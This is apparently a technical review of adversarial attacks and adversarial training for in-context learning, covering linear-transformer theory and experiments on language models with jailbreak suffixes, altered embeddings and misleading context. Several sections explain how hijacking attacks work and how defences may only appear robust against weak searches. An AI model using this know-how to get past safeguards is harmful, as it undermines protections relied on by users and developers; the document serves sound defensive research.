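Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average squared error small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the error small after an attacker has done as much damage as possible:

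min over θ of E[ max over P′ in A(P) of ( f_θ(P′) − w·x_query )² ].

Here P is a clean prompt, A(P) is the set of altered prompts the attacker may choose from, and f_θ(P′) is the model's answer to P′. In practice, the trainer attacks the current model, takes one training step on the attacked prompts, then attacks the updated model. The trainer always uses the true answer, w·x_query, as the target, so the model is trained on false examples paired with correct answers.

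The result depends heavily on A(P). If this set contains every possible change to one example, the maximum is infinite for any one-layer linear transformer with a nonzero W. The only solution is then W = 0, which makes the model always output zero. Getting a useful model of this kind therefore requires restricting A(P).

Fu and colleagues limit the size of each change separately, as do Fu and Wang. *Impact of Positional Encoding* (2025) instead limits the total change across all the inputs, including the query, so the attacker can concentrate it on a single input or spread it out. Anwar and colleagues set no explicit limit, but their training attack is a very short search, which has a similar effect.

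### Training GPT-2-style models on hijacked prompts

Anwar and colleagues used their usual 8-layer models and 40-example prompts. At each training step, they picked a random wrong task and used its answer to the query as the attacker's target. They then altered one or three examples with five steps of gradient descent towards that target. This only approximates the minimax problem, since the attacker aims for a particular wrong answer instead of the largest error.

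Adversarial pretraining used attacked prompts for all 500,000 steps, while adversarial fine-tuning began with 500,000 ordinary steps and added 100,000 on attacked prompts. Each attacked step takes about six gradient computations, five for the attack and one for the weights. Adversarial pretraining therefore takes about 3 million gradient computations and the full fine-tuning schedule about 1.1 million, compared with 0.5 million for ordinary training.

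The cheaper schedule worked about as well. Both made the models considerably harder to hijack with the kind of attack used in training, and the improvement was largest for feature attacks. Protection against other kinds of attack was less consistent:

| Altered in training | Protection against feature attacks | Protection against label attacks | Protection against joint attacks | Loss of accuracy on clean prompts |
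|---|---|---|---|---|
| inputs | strong | modest | strong | very small |
| labels | modest | good, especially with three altered examples | modest | moderate |

Training on altered inputs also protects against joint attacks, which is unsurprising because nearly all the numbers a joint attack changes belong to the input. Anwar and colleagues also trained models directly against joint attacks and found little loss of accuracy.

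The protection also worked against larger attacks than those used in training. Models trained on prompts with three altered examples resisted attacks that altered seven much better than ordinary models did, particularly if the training attacks had changed inputs. Even training with one altered input helped somewhat against attacks on seven or more. Anwar and colleagues find this success surprising because robust regression is so hard, and they think it hints that transformers can solve difficult non-convex optimisation problems in context.

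A simpler explanation may be that the model judges each example separately, say by whether its input or label looks unusual. This would take only 40 checks however many of the 40 examples were false, whereas a brute-force search would have to check 9,880 combinations to find three false examples and about 18.6 million to find seven. Protection learned on three false examples would then extend to seven.

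This explanation also fits the limited protection that training on one type of attack gives against another. A false input and a false label both break the rule y = w·x, so a model that checked each example against the others should catch both. These models mostly learned to resist the attacks they had seen in training. The loss of accuracy after training on label attacks is also consistent with this explanation. Least trimmed squares shows that an ideal defence would lose no accuracy on clean prompts of this length, so these models learned a cruder defence from label attacks.

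### How hard the test attacks searched

A defence can look strong because it was tested against a weak attack. Kumano describes adversarial training as one of the most reliable defences against altered inputs, but notes that stronger attacks later defeated many other defences that had seemed to work.

Anwar and colleagues tested the defended models with an attack stronger than the one used in training. It took 100 gradient steps instead of five and used the defended model's own weights. Adding momentum to the search made no real difference. They do not report longer searches, repeated searches from different starting points, or attacks that choose the most influential examples instead of random ones.

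These omissions matter because adversarial training can slow down the search without removing the weakness. Suppose each search step on an ordinary model closes 5% of the remaining gap between the output and the attacker's target. After 100 steps, 0.6% of the original gap is left. Now suppose training cuts the altered label's influence to a third. The speed of the search depends on the square of that influence, so each step closes about 0.56% of the remaining gap, and 57% of the original gap is left after 100 steps. The model looks robust, but an attacker could still hit the target exactly by changing the label three times as much.

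The training and test attacks also both start with the altered numbers set to zero, and a model could learn to recognise examples made this way. Starting the test attack from the original values or from random ones would show whether the protection depends on starting from zero.

The test targets also differed from the training targets. If the hidden vectors behind the test targets had a length of 20, the test targets were typically more than four times as large as the training targets. A model that had learned to keep its outputs within the usual range would miss such targets, but an attacker might still be able to push it to a wrong answer within that range. This is less of a concern because Anwar and colleagues got similar results with targets closer to the correct answers.

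A more demanding test would use an attacker that also learns. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) studies agents that learn a task from the rewards recorded in their context, and trains them against an attacker that learns to falsify those rewards. One version of the attacker is a transformer with its own record of the true rewards, so it can adapt to the agent's defence. A comparable attacker for regression would learn across many prompts which examples to alter and how.

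### Bounded changes to the last examples

Proofs about adversarial training need a simpler model, so Fu and colleagues analyse a one-layer linear transformer on noiseless regression. Each prompt has n clean examples followed by a suffix of k more, which also start out correct. The attacker can move each input in the suffix by up to a distance ε but cannot change the labels. The attacker tries to make the error as large as possible rather than force a particular output.

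The attack is meant to imitate jailbreaks that add a string of tokens to the end of a harmful request. A token can be written as a long vector of zeros with a single one. Replacing one token with another moves this vector by √2, which is more than its length of 1, so a limit that allows the swap is loose relative to the input. The theory assumes a similarly large ε, of the same order as √d, the typical length of a standard normal input. An attacker with ε = √d can cancel a typical input or double it.

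The worst attack is easy to find from the formula for the model's output. The attacker moves every altered input the full distance ε, either along W x_query or directly against it, depending on the sign of the example's label. This shifts the output by

(ε / (n + k)) · ‖W x_query‖ · Σ |y_i|,

where the sum runs over the k altered examples. The attacker chooses the direction that makes the error worse.

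Even with this formula, the average squared error is awkward to minimise. Fu and colleagues therefore train the model on an upper bound, which adds the ordinary squared error to a penalty for the attack. They prove that gradient flow on this bound converges to

W = ( ΓΛ + ε²ψ I )⁻¹ Λ,

where

Γ = (1 + 1/(n + k)) Λ + (tr(Λ)/(n + k)) I and ψ = k² tr(Λ)/(n + k)².

At ε = 0, this is the W from ordinary training on n + k examples. Training against the attack adds ε²ψ to the matrix being inverted. This term grows with the square of the distance and the square of the share of examples under attack. Adding it makes W smaller, so the model's one gradient step is shorter than under ordinary training.

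The effect on accuracy can be severe. The table shows approximate squared errors calculated from these formulas for standard normal inputs, with d = 20, 40 examples in total and ε = √20. Each row assumes the same number of altered examples in training and testing. After ordinary training, the model's factor in W is 0.66 and its error on clean prompts is 6.9.

| Altered examples | Factor in W after adversarial training | Error on clean prompts | Error under attack, ordinary training | Error under attack, adversarial training |
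|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 7.2 | 14 | 13 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 11.5 | 36 | 22 |
| 7 | 0.07 | 17.3 | 114 | 24 |

Adversarial training greatly reduces the damage when seven examples are attacked. But a model that always outputs zero has an error of 20 with or without an attack, so it would beat the adversarially trained model in the last two rows.

This is only partly because training minimises an upper bound. Minimising the exact error under attack would give almost the same result as always outputting zero when three examples are altered, and exactly the same result when four or more are. For long prompts with ε = √d, a one-layer linear transformer can do better under attack than always outputting zero only if the share of altered examples is below about π/(2d), or 8% at d = 20.

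### Where the square root comes from

The main question in Fu and colleagues' paper is whether training on short attacks can protect against long ones. Write k_train and k_test for the number of altered examples in training and testing. If both are at most of order n, and ε is of order √d, their bound on the error under attack is

O(d) + O(d²/n) + O( n² k_test² / k_train⁴ ).

The last term is n²(√k_test / k_train)⁴. From this they conclude that training on attacks of length on the order of √k is enough to defend against an attack of length k.

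The square root arises because the error depends on different powers of the two lengths. The shift in the output is proportional to k_test and to the size of W. When the training attack is strong, the size of W is proportional to 1/k_train². The squared shift is therefore proportional to k_test²/k_train⁴, so doubling the training length offsets a fourfold increase in the test length.

With k_train = 20, the ratio √k_test / k_train rises from 0.22 at a test length of 20 to 0.55 at a test length of 120. The bound contains the ratio's fourth power, which grows 36-fold. A training length of about 49 would bring the ratio for the longer attack back down to 0.22.

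With 120 clean examples in the prompt, and again with d = 20 and ε = √20, a model trained on attacks of length 20 has an error of about 24 under an attack of the same length and 55 under one of length 120. Without adversarial training, the errors would be about 107 and 1,030. Training on short attacks thus substantially protects the model against much longer ones, although always outputting zero would still do better.

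The square-root rule stops longer attacks from weakening the guarantee, but the guarantee is still weak when prompts are long. If k_train = √k_test, the last term of the bound does not depend on k_test, but it equals n² up to a constant. To keep this term from growing with n, k_train² must be at least of order n·k_test. The theorem already requires k_test to be at most of order n, so k_train must grow at least in proportion to k_test.

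The bound also cannot show that the trained model is useful under attack. Before it is simplified into orders of magnitude, the bound is at least 2 tr(Λ). A model that ignores its prompt and always outputs zero has an error of ½ tr(Λ) on the same scale, so the bound is at least four times larger. It is this loose because it leaves out a negative term that reflects how much the model learns from its examples. The theorem does correctly describe how W shrinks, and Fu and colleagues also tested the predicted ratio on language models.

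### Attacks on the embeddings

A language model turns each token into a vector called an embedding. Searching for a harmful string of tokens is slow because tokens are discrete, but an attacker can adjust embeddings by gradient descent. Several groups therefore train language models on altered embeddings, a method called continuous adversarial training. Fu and Wang ask why this should protect against attacks made of real tokens.

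They add an embedding matrix B to the one-layer linear transformer, so the model receives Bx instead of x. During training, the attacker can move the embedding of every example by up to ε. At test time, the attacker can instead move the last k raw inputs by up to ρ. Neither attack changes the labels or the query.

As before, Fu and Wang minimise an upper bound on the training loss. The trained model again averages its examples, this time with

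W = Bᵀ ( B ΓΛ Bᵀ + tr(Λ) ε² I )⁻¹ B Λ,

where Γ is the same as before but with n examples in total. The singular values of B are the factors by which it stretches inputs along a set of perpendicular directions. For standard normal inputs, W gives a direction with singular value s the weight

s² / ( (1 + (d + 1)/n) s² + d ε² ).

If ε is zero, this weight does not depend on s. When the attacker can move the embeddings, the model relies less on directions that B stretches only slightly, because a shift of ε matters more in those directions.

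With smaller weights, an attacker who moves the raw inputs also has less effect, and this explains how training on embeddings can protect against changes to the inputs. Fu and Wang express it as a bound on the error under attack:

O( (1 + kρ²/n²) · Σ s_i⁴ / (s_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1),

where s_min is the smallest singular value. The bound falls as ε grows. Its dependence on k looks too weak, because the attacker's shift is proportional to k and its square should contribute k²ρ²/n². This does not change the role of ε.

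The theorem requires the embeddings to have no more dimensions than the inputs, which is realistic for a language model because its vocabulary is usually much larger than its embedding dimension. But the theorem doesn't determine which matrix B training will produce. For standard normal inputs, the training loss keeps falling as B's singular values grow. Large embeddings make a shift of size ε negligible, so the weights return to their ordinary values and the protection disappears. If training can enlarge B, the model could therefore do well in training without becoming more robust to changes in the raw inputs.

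### The regulariser

Fu and Wang read the bound as favouring an embedding matrix whose singular values are neither too large nor too small. They therefore add a penalty to the training loss,

β Σ (s_i − s̄)²,

where s̄ is the average singular value and β sets the strength of the penalty. It pulls all the singular values towards their average. They call the resulting method ER-CAT and tested it on six language models.

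An example with two dimensions, very long prompts and ε = 1 shows why the bound supports using this penalty. The fraction in the bound is 82/2, or 41, when the singular values are 3 and 1, but only 32/17, or about 1.9, when both are 2.

Evening out singular values of 3 and 1 to 2 and 2 makes the model slightly easier to shift, even though the bound falls by a factor of more than 20. The attacker's expected squared shift is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. For singular values of 3 and 1, the formula gives weights of 0.82 and 0.33, so the sum is 0.78. For two singular values of 2, both weights are 0.67 and the sum is 0.89.

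The bound appears to go wrong by using the smallest singular value in the denominator for every direction. In the exact formula, the denominator for each direction contains that direction's own singular value, so a small singular value reduces both the model's use of that direction and the attacker's influence through it.

The penalty could still be useful in the linear model, mainly by improving accuracy at a similar level of robustness. In this example, evening out the singular values cuts the squared error on clean prompts from 0.48 to 0.22.

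### Why unlimited attacks still work

In both theories, adversarial training protects the linear model by making W smaller. This works against an attacker who can move inputs only a fixed distance, because the shift in the output shrinks with W. An attacker without that limit can compensate by making a larger change.

For the four-example prompt used earlier, the correct answer is 3, and the model outputs 2.25 when W = I. Suppose adversarial training reduces W to a quarter of the identity matrix. An attacker who can move all four inputs by a distance of 1 can then shift the output by only 0.62, down from 2.47. An attacker who can change the first label without limit can still force an output of exactly −10, but needs a label of −167 instead of −47. The smaller W also lowers the output on the clean prompt from 2.25 to 0.56.

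More generally, Fu and colleagues prove that a model trained their way still averages its examples as usual, and their formula gives an invertible W for every finite ε. Anwar and colleagues' formulas for the altered example therefore still work, however strong the bounded attacks in training were.

GPT-2-style transformers could instead learn to cap the influence of extreme examples. The very small loss of accuracy after training against feature attacks suggests those models did more than take a shorter step. Measuring the output as an altered input grows would help show what they learned. If training had only reduced the input's influence, a large enough change would still move the output to the target, but with a cap the output would level off before reaching it.

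## Evidence from large language models

A pretrained language model has no hidden vector w and no known learning rule, so experiments on such models can check the broad predictions of the simplified theory but rarely its formulas. Many of these experiments also use small or old models.

| Prediction | Evidence from pretrained language models |
|---|---|
| Correct statements can change an answer, and repetition strengthens the effect | supported, mainly in models from 2019 to 2024 |
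| Context that resembles the question misleads more than unrelated context | supported in models of up to 13 billion parameters |
| Deeper models withstand more misleading statements | supported in GPT-2, but nobody has varied depth alone |
| Larger models resist false examples better | contradicted in one recent family, mixed elsewhere |
| Longer training prompts make a model more robust | untested |
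| One altered example can force any output | untested in this form |
| Training on short attacks protects against longer ones | supported for jailbreaks, though the square-root rule is untested |
| Training on altered embeddings protects against attacks made of text | supported, at a cost in usefulness |
| Evening out the embedding matrix improves that trade-off | unclear |
| Language models learn from examples by gradient descent | disputed |

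### True statements that change an answer

Jiang and colleagues needed more context to mislead some models than others. The sentence "The Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago" misled both GPT-2 and the basic version of Google's Gemma-2B. For the version of Gemma trained to follow instructions, they had to add a second true sentence, about the Chicago river. For LLaMA-2-7B, a larger model from Meta, they needed eight copies of the first sentence.

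They then ran a larger test on CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 prompts that pairs each true answer with a false one. Before each prompt they put up to five copies of a sentence, which was either an instruction not to think of the false answer or a true statement that this answer was wrong. With more copies, the models more often rated the false answer as more likely than the true one. This is a weaker result than a full hijack, because a third answer may be more likely than both.

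### Recall by association

Jiang and colleagues suggest that a language model works like an associative memory, which uses the words in its prompt as clues and returns whatever fits them best. "Chicago" would then be a clue for the answer Chicago even in a sentence that denies it. This explanation does not involve any learning from examples.

In Jiang and colleagues' mathematical version, each word has a string of binary digits that stand for hidden properties, such as being French or being a capital. The prompt never contains the answer itself, but tends to contain words whose strings differ from the answer's in only a few digits. They prove that one softmax attention layer can find the answer with arbitrarily small error if the prompt is long enough. In their construction, attention weights all the prompt's words equally. The value matrix then transforms the resulting average to score each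 candidate by the share of those words that differ from it in exactly one digit. When they put value matrices of this kind into trained models, accuracy hardly fell.

A three-digit case shows how an attacker could exploit this. Suppose the prompt contains 001, 010 and 100. All three are one digit away from 000, so 000 wins with three votes, while 011 gets two. An attacker who wants 011 to win can add the neighbours of 011, which are 001, 010 and 111, without ever writing 011 itself. One copy of these ties the two candidates at five votes each, and a second copy gives 011 eight votes to seven. Jiang and colleagues saw something similar in real models, where "France" could push the answer towards "French", which plain copying would not explain.

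Li and colleagues treat the same behaviour as learning. They regard "Rafael Nadal is not good at playing" as an input with the correct label "basketball", and the question about Nadal's best sport as a nearby input with a different label, "tennis". Both accounts predict that repetition strengthens the attack, so the effect of repetition does not distinguish between them. An instruction not to think of Guam is easier to explain by association, since it does not answer any question about the Eiffel Tower.

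The associative theory covers only a single layer. It also ignores word order, so it cannot represent what "not" applies to. The instruction-tuned Gemma model was somewhat sensitive to "not", which suggests that it does more than match clues. Jiang and colleagues did not test commercial models. They suspected that larger models have the same weakness but are harder to exploit.

### Counting repetitions in GPT-2

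Li and colleagues added copies of a true but misleading sentence before a question until a model's answer changed, and counted the copies needed. They tested 300 to 700 cases of each of four kinds of fact: people's native languages, citizenships and best sports, and the cities where landmarks stand.

The experiments covered the four sizes of GPT-2, which have 12, 24, 36 and 48 layers. On average, the deeper models withstood more copies. In the Nadal example, the three smallest models switched from "tennis" to "basketball" after 2, 8 and 11 copies.

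These models differed in size as well as depth. The largest GPT-2 has four times as many layers as the smallest, but also about twelve times as many parameters and internal vectors twice as long. Larger models tend to recall facts more accurately. In Li and colleagues' theory, a more accurate memory makes a model harder to hijack at any depth, so better recall alone could produce the trend.

The theory also predicts a much smaller effect of depth. If the total step is the same at every depth, as Li and colleagues argue, their formula implies that the number of copies needed to reduce F, the remaining influence of the memory, to a given level is proportional to

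L (1 − F^(1/L)).

Going from 12 to 36 layers raises this number by about 1% for F = 0.6 and 6% for F = 0.1. In the Nadal example, it rose more than fivefold. A single example is weak evidence, but finer gradient steps alone would not explain an effect near that size.

Li and colleagues left out cases in which the answer had not changed before the prompt reached the model's maximum length. Leaving out these most resistant cases understates each model's robustness, probably by the most for the most robust model. The omission is therefore unlikely to have created the trend, but it makes the averages hard to interpret. Two models could both average five copies even if one changes its answer on 90% of the facts and the other on only 10%.

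All four models accept prompts of up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the test cannot show whether training on longer prompts helps. GPT-2 also dates from 2019, and no published study appears to have repeated the count on models released in 2025 or 2026.

### Copying, relevance and size

Some of the hijacking may come from a simple tendency to repeat words from the prompt. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports that language models give a word a higher score if it has already appeared in the prompt, even if the word is random. The paper calls this "contextual entrainment" and traces it to particular attention heads.

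Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured how the habit changes with model size. They put a short text before a factual question and recorded how much it raised the score of a wrong answer named in the text. These are scores before softmax, so an increase of 1 multiplies a word's odds against any unaffected word by about 2.7. The results for the smallest and largest models in the Cerebras-GPT family were:

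| Text before the question | Increase in the wrong answer's score, 111 million parameters | Increase in the wrong answer's score, 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| a false answer to the question | 9.69 | 2.30 |
| a true statement on a related topic | 7.06 | 3.90 |
| a random word | 0.82 | 1.97 |

The related statement most closely resembles hijacking by correct examples. It raised the score of the right answer as well as the wrong one, by 1.35 for the right answer in the smallest model and 3.34 in the largest. Overall, it multiplied the odds of the wrong answer against the right one by about 300 in the smallest model, but by less than two in the largest. This supports the prediction that larger models better resist true but misleading statements, although depth and width again increased together. In both models, the related statement raised the wrong answer's score more than a random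 word did, as the theory predicts for examples close to the query.

Random words had more effect in larger models. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better both at copying patterns and at resisting claims that conflict with what they learned in training, and that a random word contains no such claim. They found the same opposing trends in Pythia, another family of models from 2023.

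In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) studied how whole sentences in the prompt affect 26 models, including the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families from 2025. With opinion statements, larger models were less likely to repeat a sentence from the prompt, but the sentence raised the probability of other sentences on similar topics more than it did in smaller models. This looks more like association than copying.

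Liu and Chu also switched off the 2–4% of attention heads that contributed most consistently to the repetition, which roughly halved the effect in six models. Switching off these heads raised accuracy from 60.7% to 64.5% when a true statement about something else came before the question. The unaltered models scored 77.5% without such a statement. The remaining loss may come from copying that these heads do not control, or from association.

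### Models released in 2026

The closest tests on newer models use false or meaningless context. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned 700 false theories, some of them real pseudoscience, into 3,500 test prompts. Each prompt states a theory, gives several examples that follow it and then asks for the real answer to a new question. The wording hints that the theory is, for example, somebody's personal idea, but never calls it false.

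OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave the real answer to 50% of the questions and the false theory's answer to 40%. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the false theory's answer to 82%, and four other models from 2026 gave it to 50–57%. Some of these answers may reflect a misunderstanding of the task, since even a person might think the point was to apply the theory.

Li, Liu and colleagues tested Qwen3 models without instruction tuning on prompts that stated a false theory and gave examples. The examples influenced the answers more than the statement did. Among answers that matched either the correct answer or the false theory's, removing the examples raised the share of correct ones by 30 percentage points, while removing the statement raised it by 8.

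Larger Qwen3 models were slightly worse at resisting the false theories. From 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, scores on a general test of in-context learning rose from 45% to 72%, while the share of real answers fell from 28% to 24%. This contradicts the prediction in *Bigger Is Safer* that larger models resist false examples better. That paper's own test of 21 models had given the prediction only mixed support. The Qwen3 result does fit Li and colleagues' theory, which implies that a model that learns readily from its prompt is easier to mislead.

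Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of made-up words before ordinary test questions. This changed the average accuracy of GPT-5.5 by at most 0.9 percentage points on any of four tests, but accuracy on individual questions changed more. On the tenth of questions with the largest drops, accuracy fell by up to 12 points for GPT-5.5 and up to 53 points for Mistral-Large-3. On other questions, the meaningless text improved accuracy.

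This is not hijacking, because the text did not steer the model towards a chosen answer. But the result weakly supports one part of the theory, which predicts that queries near the classification boundary are easiest to flip. A model's answers tended to change more on questions where it was already uncertain, with a correlation of about 0.2. The affected questions also differed from model to model, so an attacker could not easily use one model to find another's weak points.

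### Training on short attacks

Fu and colleagues' theory predicts that training on short attacks protects against longer ones. To test this, they trained five open language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests that ended in an adversarial suffix. They used suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens in training and 5 to 120 in testing.

Training on suffixes of 20 tokens cut the attacks' success rate by at least 30% in every experiment, including those with suffixes of 120 tokens. This training took 12–14 hours per model, compared with 18–20 hours for suffixes of 50 tokens. The models became somewhat less useful on ordinary requests.

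The theory also predicts that attack success depends on √k_test / k_train, where k_test and k_train are the suffix lengths in testing and training. For the attack used in training, the correlation between success and this ratio was above 0.7 in all five models. Results for other suffix attacks were mixed, and none of their correlations was statistically significant in Llama-3-8B. In some cases this was because training had stopped nearly all the attacks, which left little variation to explain.

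The high correlations do not establish that the rule depends on the square root of k_test. Across the 48 combinations of lengths that Fu and colleagues tested, the square-root ratio has a correlation of 0.96 with k_test / k_train and 0.83 with 1 / k_train alone, so several different rules would fit about equally well. The experiment supports the practical claim that training on short attacks helps against long ones, but testing the exact rule would require comparing different powers of k_test.

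Fu and colleagues also tested an attack that does not use a suffix. Training on 20-token suffixes cut its success rate against Vicuna-7B from 84% to 42%, but training on 50-token suffixes cut it only to 55%. The theory covers only suffix attacks, so it does not apply to these results.

### Training on altered embeddings

Fu and Wang tested continuous adversarial training and ER-CAT, their variant of it that adds a penalty on uneven singular values, on six open models. The table shows success rates averaged over six jailbreak attacks. Usefulness is the win rate against an older OpenAI model, as judged by another language model.

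| Model | Attack success: untrained / continuous / ER-CAT | Usefulness: untrained / continuous / ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60.1% / 7.6% / 10.9% | 77% / 37% / 65% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% / 4.9% / 5.8% | 91% / 16% / 29% |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2% / 12.4% / 5.7% | 87% / 68% / 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% / 2.1% / 2.5% | 86% / 46% / 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8% / 12.5% / 9.0% | 91% / 77% / 74% |
| Gemma-2B | 21.7% / 6.1% / 6.3% | 64% / 42% / 40% |

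Here "untrained" means without adversarial training. Altering embeddings clearly protected the models against text-based attacks, as the theory predicts, but all six models became less useful, some drastically.

Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT gives a better balance between robustness and usefulness. This fits the results for Vicuna, which kept much more of its usefulness with a small loss of robustness, and Llama-2, which became much more robust with a small loss of usefulness. But ER-CAT did not beat ordinary continuous training on both measures in any model, and it did worse on both in Llama-3.1 and Gemma.

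It is also unclear whether the penalty caused the differences. Fu and Wang weighted the adversarial part of the training loss at 0.1 in ER-CAT and 0.5 in ordinary continuous training, and that change alone could alter the balance. The results changed little when they varied the penalty's strength fivefold, but they suspect the optimiser's automatic rescaling hid the effect of this variation. A run with the lower weight and no penalty would show how much the penalty contributes.

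These experiments measured whether models refused harmful requests, not whether their ordinary answers resisted hijacking. Li, Liu and colleagues came closer to testing that. They trained four models on a mixture of prompts, some with valid examples and some with examples that followed a rule that did not apply, always with the real answer as the target. This resembles adversarial training, although they did not search for the most damaging examples. On average, accuracy on the false-theory test rose by 9% and the score for ordinary in-context learning by 6%. Existing methods that train models only to follow examples lowered accuracy on false theories by up to 15 percentage points.

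### Do language models learn by gradient descent?

The theory of linear transformers would apply more directly if language models also learned from their prompts by gradient descent. Liu and Chu describe two competing accounts of how language models learn in context. In 2023, Dai and colleagues argued that the models implicitly perform gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues traced in-context learning to induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it.

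The case for gradient descent starts from an identity. If a linear attention layer compares a query q with vectors z_i from the prompt and adds the corresponding vectors e_i to an existing output W₀q, its output is

W₀q + Σ e_i (z_i · q) = (W₀ + Σ e_i z_iᵀ) q.

In a linear attention layer, the examples in the prompt act like a temporary change to the layer's weights. This change is a sum with one term per example, and each term contains a vector e_i. A gradient step changes a linear layer by a sum of the same form, in which each e_i is proportional to the layer's error on example i. But the sum has this form in any linear attention layer, even one with random weights, so to show that a model performs gradient descent, researchers must also show that its e_i behave like errors. With softmax attention, the correspondence is only approximate.

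Some findings are hard to reconcile with the gradient account. Liu and Chu cite earlier work in which examples with incorrect labels still improved accuracy. A gradient step on wrong labels should generally reduce accuracy, so the examples may have helped by showing the topic or the format. Researchers also improve accuracy by reordering examples, which would not change a gradient step that sums over all of them. However, order would matter if the model took a separate step for each example.

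Copying is also an incomplete explanation. In the false-theory test, models often applied a rule to a new question, whose answer usually isn't in the prompt. The Qwen3 models mostly still did this when only the examples remained, so they could work out a rule from examples. This is evidence of learning, but it doesn't show that the models learned by gradient descent. *Llama See, Llama Do* describes another mechanism, contextual entrainment, as distinct from the copying done by induction heads.

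The evidence up to 2026 is easiest to explain if language models combine copying, association and some form of rule learning. It is still an open question whether the rule learning is gradient descent. Hijacking is possible under all of these accounts, but Li and colleagues' explanation of why depth helps depends on gradient descent.

### From vectors to text

Anwar and colleagues' theorem requires an example whose input or label can be any real number, but a language model reads tokens from a fixed list. An attacker can write a label of −47,000 in place of −47, but the model's embeddings of those digits are not a thousand times larger. The theorem's mechanism therefore does not carry over to text, though an attacker may achieve the same result another way. Qiang, Zhou and Zhu showed that altered examples can hijack language models, but no one has tested whether changing one example is generally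 enough to force any chosen answer.

Fu and colleagues compare each token of a suffix to one labelled example. A regression example has a separate input and label, whereas a token in a language model is both the input at its own position and the correct prediction for the previous position. The attacks on language models also have a target output, which the attacker in their theory lacks.

Repeating a sentence in the context can make a gradient step overshoot in Li and colleagues' linear model, but in a single softmax layer the extra copies can only take a larger share of a fixed total attention weight. The linear formula is least reliable for long runs of repeated sentences, which the GPT-2 experiment used to test the deeper models.

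Word order also matters, since moving "not" to another sentence can turn a true statement into a false one. The linear formulas treat the prompt as an unordered set of examples, so they cannot represent the effect of word order.

Language models also have much stronger prior knowledge than most of the synthetic models. When Li, Liu and colleagues removed both the false theory and its examples from the prompt, the Qwen3 models' share of real answers rose by 44 percentage points, so in many cases the models could already give the real answer and the prompt had overridden it. Li and colleagues' classifier, with its stored direction β*, partly captures this.

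The simplified theory does not model instruction tuning, which can greatly reduce hijacking. Liu and Chu placed a true statement about a different subject before factual questions. Accuracy fell by an average of 32 percentage points in the base versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and by 4 in the instruction-tuned versions. False statements about the question's own subject still lowered the tuned models' accuracy by 17 points on average, and by 24 in Llama-3.1-8B.
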